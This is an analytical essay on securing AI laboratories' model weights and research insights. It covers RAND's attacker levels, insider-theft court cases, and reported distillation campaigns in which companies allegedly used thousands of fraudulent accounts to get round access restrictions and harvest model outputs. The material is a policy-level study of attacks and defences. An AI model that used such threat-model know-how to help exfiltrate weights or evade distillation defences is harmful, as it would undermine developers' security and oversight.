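RAND has published two frameworks that link the skill of an attacker to the defences needed to stop one. The 2024 study covers weights and draws on interviews with 32 experts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended it to insights after a workshop with 20. Both use the same five levels of attacker:

| Level | Rough resources for one operation | Who operates at this level |
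|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, and insiders |
| 4 | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
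| 5 | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with state support | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

Each security level describes the defences that should stop attackers in the category with the same number. A laboratory at security level 3 can probably stop a criminal syndicate or a disgruntled employee, but should not expect to stop an intelligence agency.

A departing engineer belongs at level 3. The engineer has far less money and technical skill than a syndicate, but already has access that the syndicate would have to break in to get. RAND groups the two because defending against either costs about the same. Zhang, Ding and the Micron engineers all fit level 3. Yanjun Xu, the Chinese intelligence officer who targeted GE Aviation, fits level 4. An engineer recruited by such an officer would also fit level 4, because the engineer would have an agency's money and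 training as well as an employee's access.

Many of the thefts in the court records match a specific measure in the framework for insights:

| What happened | Measure that might have stopped it | Security level |
|---|---|---|
| Ding pasted documents into a notes application | Controls on the clipboard and on screen captures | 3 |
| Zhang's downloads jumped on the weekend before he resigned | Software that flags unusual behaviour by a user | 3 |
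| Kenny Wang copied Micron's files to a USB drive | A ban on removable storage | 3 |
| Ding lent an intern his badge | Biometric entry to high-risk areas | 4 |
| Ding spent five months in China while working for Google | Strict rules on foreign travel, and remote work only from approved places | 4 |
| Jizhong Chen allegedly photographed a secure work area | A ban on outside devices there | 4 |
| Park copied Samsung's recipe into a notebook | Searches of people leaving secure areas | 4 |

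Level 3 would have interfered with most of the copying. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a laboratory could reach level 3 and still be recognisable as a company, though employees would notice the restrictions. Level 4 also involves monitoring staff for signs of risk, reviewing their publications and requiring them to report relationships. Protecting some insights at level 5 would require isolated buildings, government-style clearances and possibly living quarters on site.

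The experts at the workshop disagreed about whether those costs are worth paying. Those from traditional cybersecurity doubted the value of expensive physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, while most of those from intelligence thought them essential against a state. The court cases can't resolve this disagreement, because nearly all of the thieves in them were at level 3.

RAND concluded in its 2024 study that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable states, and that the necessary measures might take five years to develop and put in place.

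### Reasons to expect the same thefts

The old cases most closely resemble the situation at AI laboratories in the threat from insiders. The people who copied files from Apple, Micron, Samsung and Google all had permission to read them. The experts at the RAND workshop expected AI companies to face the same threat, and they worried most about human intelligence, which includes bribery, planted recruits and careless talk. They thought former employees were a practical source of insights even for an amateur.

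The motives carry over too. Zhang and Kenny Wang had jobs waiting, and CXMT paid its Korean recruits several times what Samsung did. AI laboratories employ many people with valuable knowledge, and their rivals have the money to hire them. Beijing has made AI a priority, as it did memory chips when the state set up Jinhua. Companies and local governments in China can earn favour by bringing in foreign technology, whether or not an official asks them to steal it.

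Late detection matters more for AI than it did for cars or chips. Google took 19 months to find Ding's first uploads, about six times as long as the lag between closed and open models. An owner who learns of a theft that late has lost the advantage before taking legal action. The theft of a handwritten recipe from Samsung in 2016 also went undetected for years.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that the value of a stolen insight depends on what the thief's employer can already do. Jinhua could do very little without UMC, and Ding's company, Zhisuan, had two full-time employees. Moonshot published a model 64 days behind the best closed one, so it clearly has the chips, data and people to use a good idea. In this respect the leading Chinese AI companies are much more like CXMT, which had the money and engineers, than like Jinhua.

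AI researchers are also used to talking about their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the field values openness, and that researchers may not know which details their employer considers secret. Samsung's engineers, by contrast, knew that the 18-nanometre recipe was confidential.

### Reasons to doubt the comparison

None of the court cases involved model weights, and the engineers' methods of copying files would often fail with weights. Zhang and Ding took documents they could open on their work laptops. RAND's framework for securing weights forbids storing them on laptops from security level 2 upwards, so an engineer at a laboratory that followed this rule would have to get a terabyte out of a guarded server.

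By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked. The models came from Meta, which had shared its model with approved researchers, and the French company Mistral, which blamed an employee of a customer with early access. These leaks are better precedents for weights than the Apple and Micron cases, and neither involved an engineer leaving for a Chinese company.

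The state link is weak as well. People who worry about stolen model weights mostly fear theft by governments, and no court has yet upheld a finding that someone took AI secrets for a government. Xu's operation against GE Aviation shows that Chinese intelligence recruits insiders at technology companies. His case is a much better guide than Ding's to what a state would do, but it concerned jet engines.

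The strongest objection is that a Chinese laboratory has easier ways to catch up. It can query an American model through ordinary accounts or hire people who know how to build one, and neither requires an insider to risk prison. If those methods work well enough, there may be few AI theft cases because few companies need to steal files, not because thieves are good at hiding.

### Distillation as an alternative to theft

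Developers legitimately distil their own models by training smaller, cheaper versions on a larger model's answers. In 2026 American companies and agencies accused Chinese laboratories of secretly distilling, on a huge scale, models they had no right to use this way.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) made the first of that company's large accusations in February. In June it wrote to US senators about Alibaba, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. It published more figures in September, which appear in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). All the numbers below are Anthropic's own, and count exchanges with its Claude models:

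| Date of accusation | Accused | Exchanges | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | Over 16 million, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts | Up to February 2026 |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million, through 25,000 fake accounts | April to June 2026 |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
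| September 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| September 2026 | Zhipu (Z.AI) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |

The periods overlap and differ in length, so the sum of the rows would be meaningless. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day over 14 days, roughly half Alibaba's rate over three months, though its total is about a twelfth of Alibaba's. The two Alibaba figures are hard to reconcile unless traffic rose steeply in July or Anthropic later traced more accounts to the company.

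OpenAI made a similar complaint to the House Select Committee on China, saying that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions and collected its models' answers, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal.

The American government went further than the companies. In the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these six companies had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of words that models process) since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy.

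The evidence that distillation is the core is thin. The agencies published no measure of how much worse the Chinese models would be without it. Some of their dates also conflict. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The list may cover later versions of V3, or someone may have merged two lists. The claim that the Chinese government was aware of the distillation also shows little, since a government can know what its companies are doing without having asked for it.

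China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including in the US. The argument is right about the technique, but it doesn't address the complaint about fake accounts.

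Distillation can transfer a lot of ability. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested this by training a model on the full written reasoning of its own Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model solved 80.4 percent of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 71.8 percent when it learned from summaries of the reasoning instead. Anthropic therefore tries hardest to hide the reasoning.

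Training on another model's answers can also be quick. The agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Raschka dates Fable 5's public debut to around 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. If the allegation is right, Moonshot turned the answers into part of a finished model in about five weeks. FBI agents had not yet charged Zhang five weeks after he copied Apple's files.

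Distillation has limits that theft doesn't. It copies what a model can do but doesn't reveal how its developer built it, so a company that relies on distillation will tend to follow rather than lead. A company can't query a model that hasn't been released. The company also needs its own chips to train the copy, whereas stolen weights are ready to run.

Defences may also make distillation harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new measures cut the data distillers collect by about 90 to 99 percent. However, Anthropic was evaluating its own defences, and distillers can switch to a less protected American model. If most developers adopted similar defences, stolen weights and insights would become more valuable to the Chinese laboratories, and insiders might get better offers. The Apple and Micron cases would then become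 more relevant.

### Hiring as an alternative to theft

A lab can also get a rival's know-how by hiring the people who have it. A new employee may know from years of experience what failed, which documents seldom record, and can answer questions about it. The skills belong to the employee, and California voids most contracts that bar people from joining a competitor, so a recruit there does not need the kind of cover that CXMT gave some of its Korean engineers.

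CXMT is the best evidence of what a company can achieve by hiring a rival's engineers, and of how easily such hiring turns into theft. It had Samsung's technology as well as Samsung's engineers, and a chip maker needs both because hundreds of exact settings are hard to remember.

An AI laboratory might not need copied files to acquire another laboratory's training method. If the valuable part of the method takes three sentences to explain, a researcher can leave with all of it in memory and may not think of it as a secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list former employees as a separate risk partly for this reason. Their example, an unnamed engineer who uploaded technical files and left to start a company, matches Ding's case.

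A memorised fact can still be a trade secret. But prosecutors convicted Ding using 105 documents and a log of his uploads, and they would have no such documents or upload log against a researcher who had only memorised the information.
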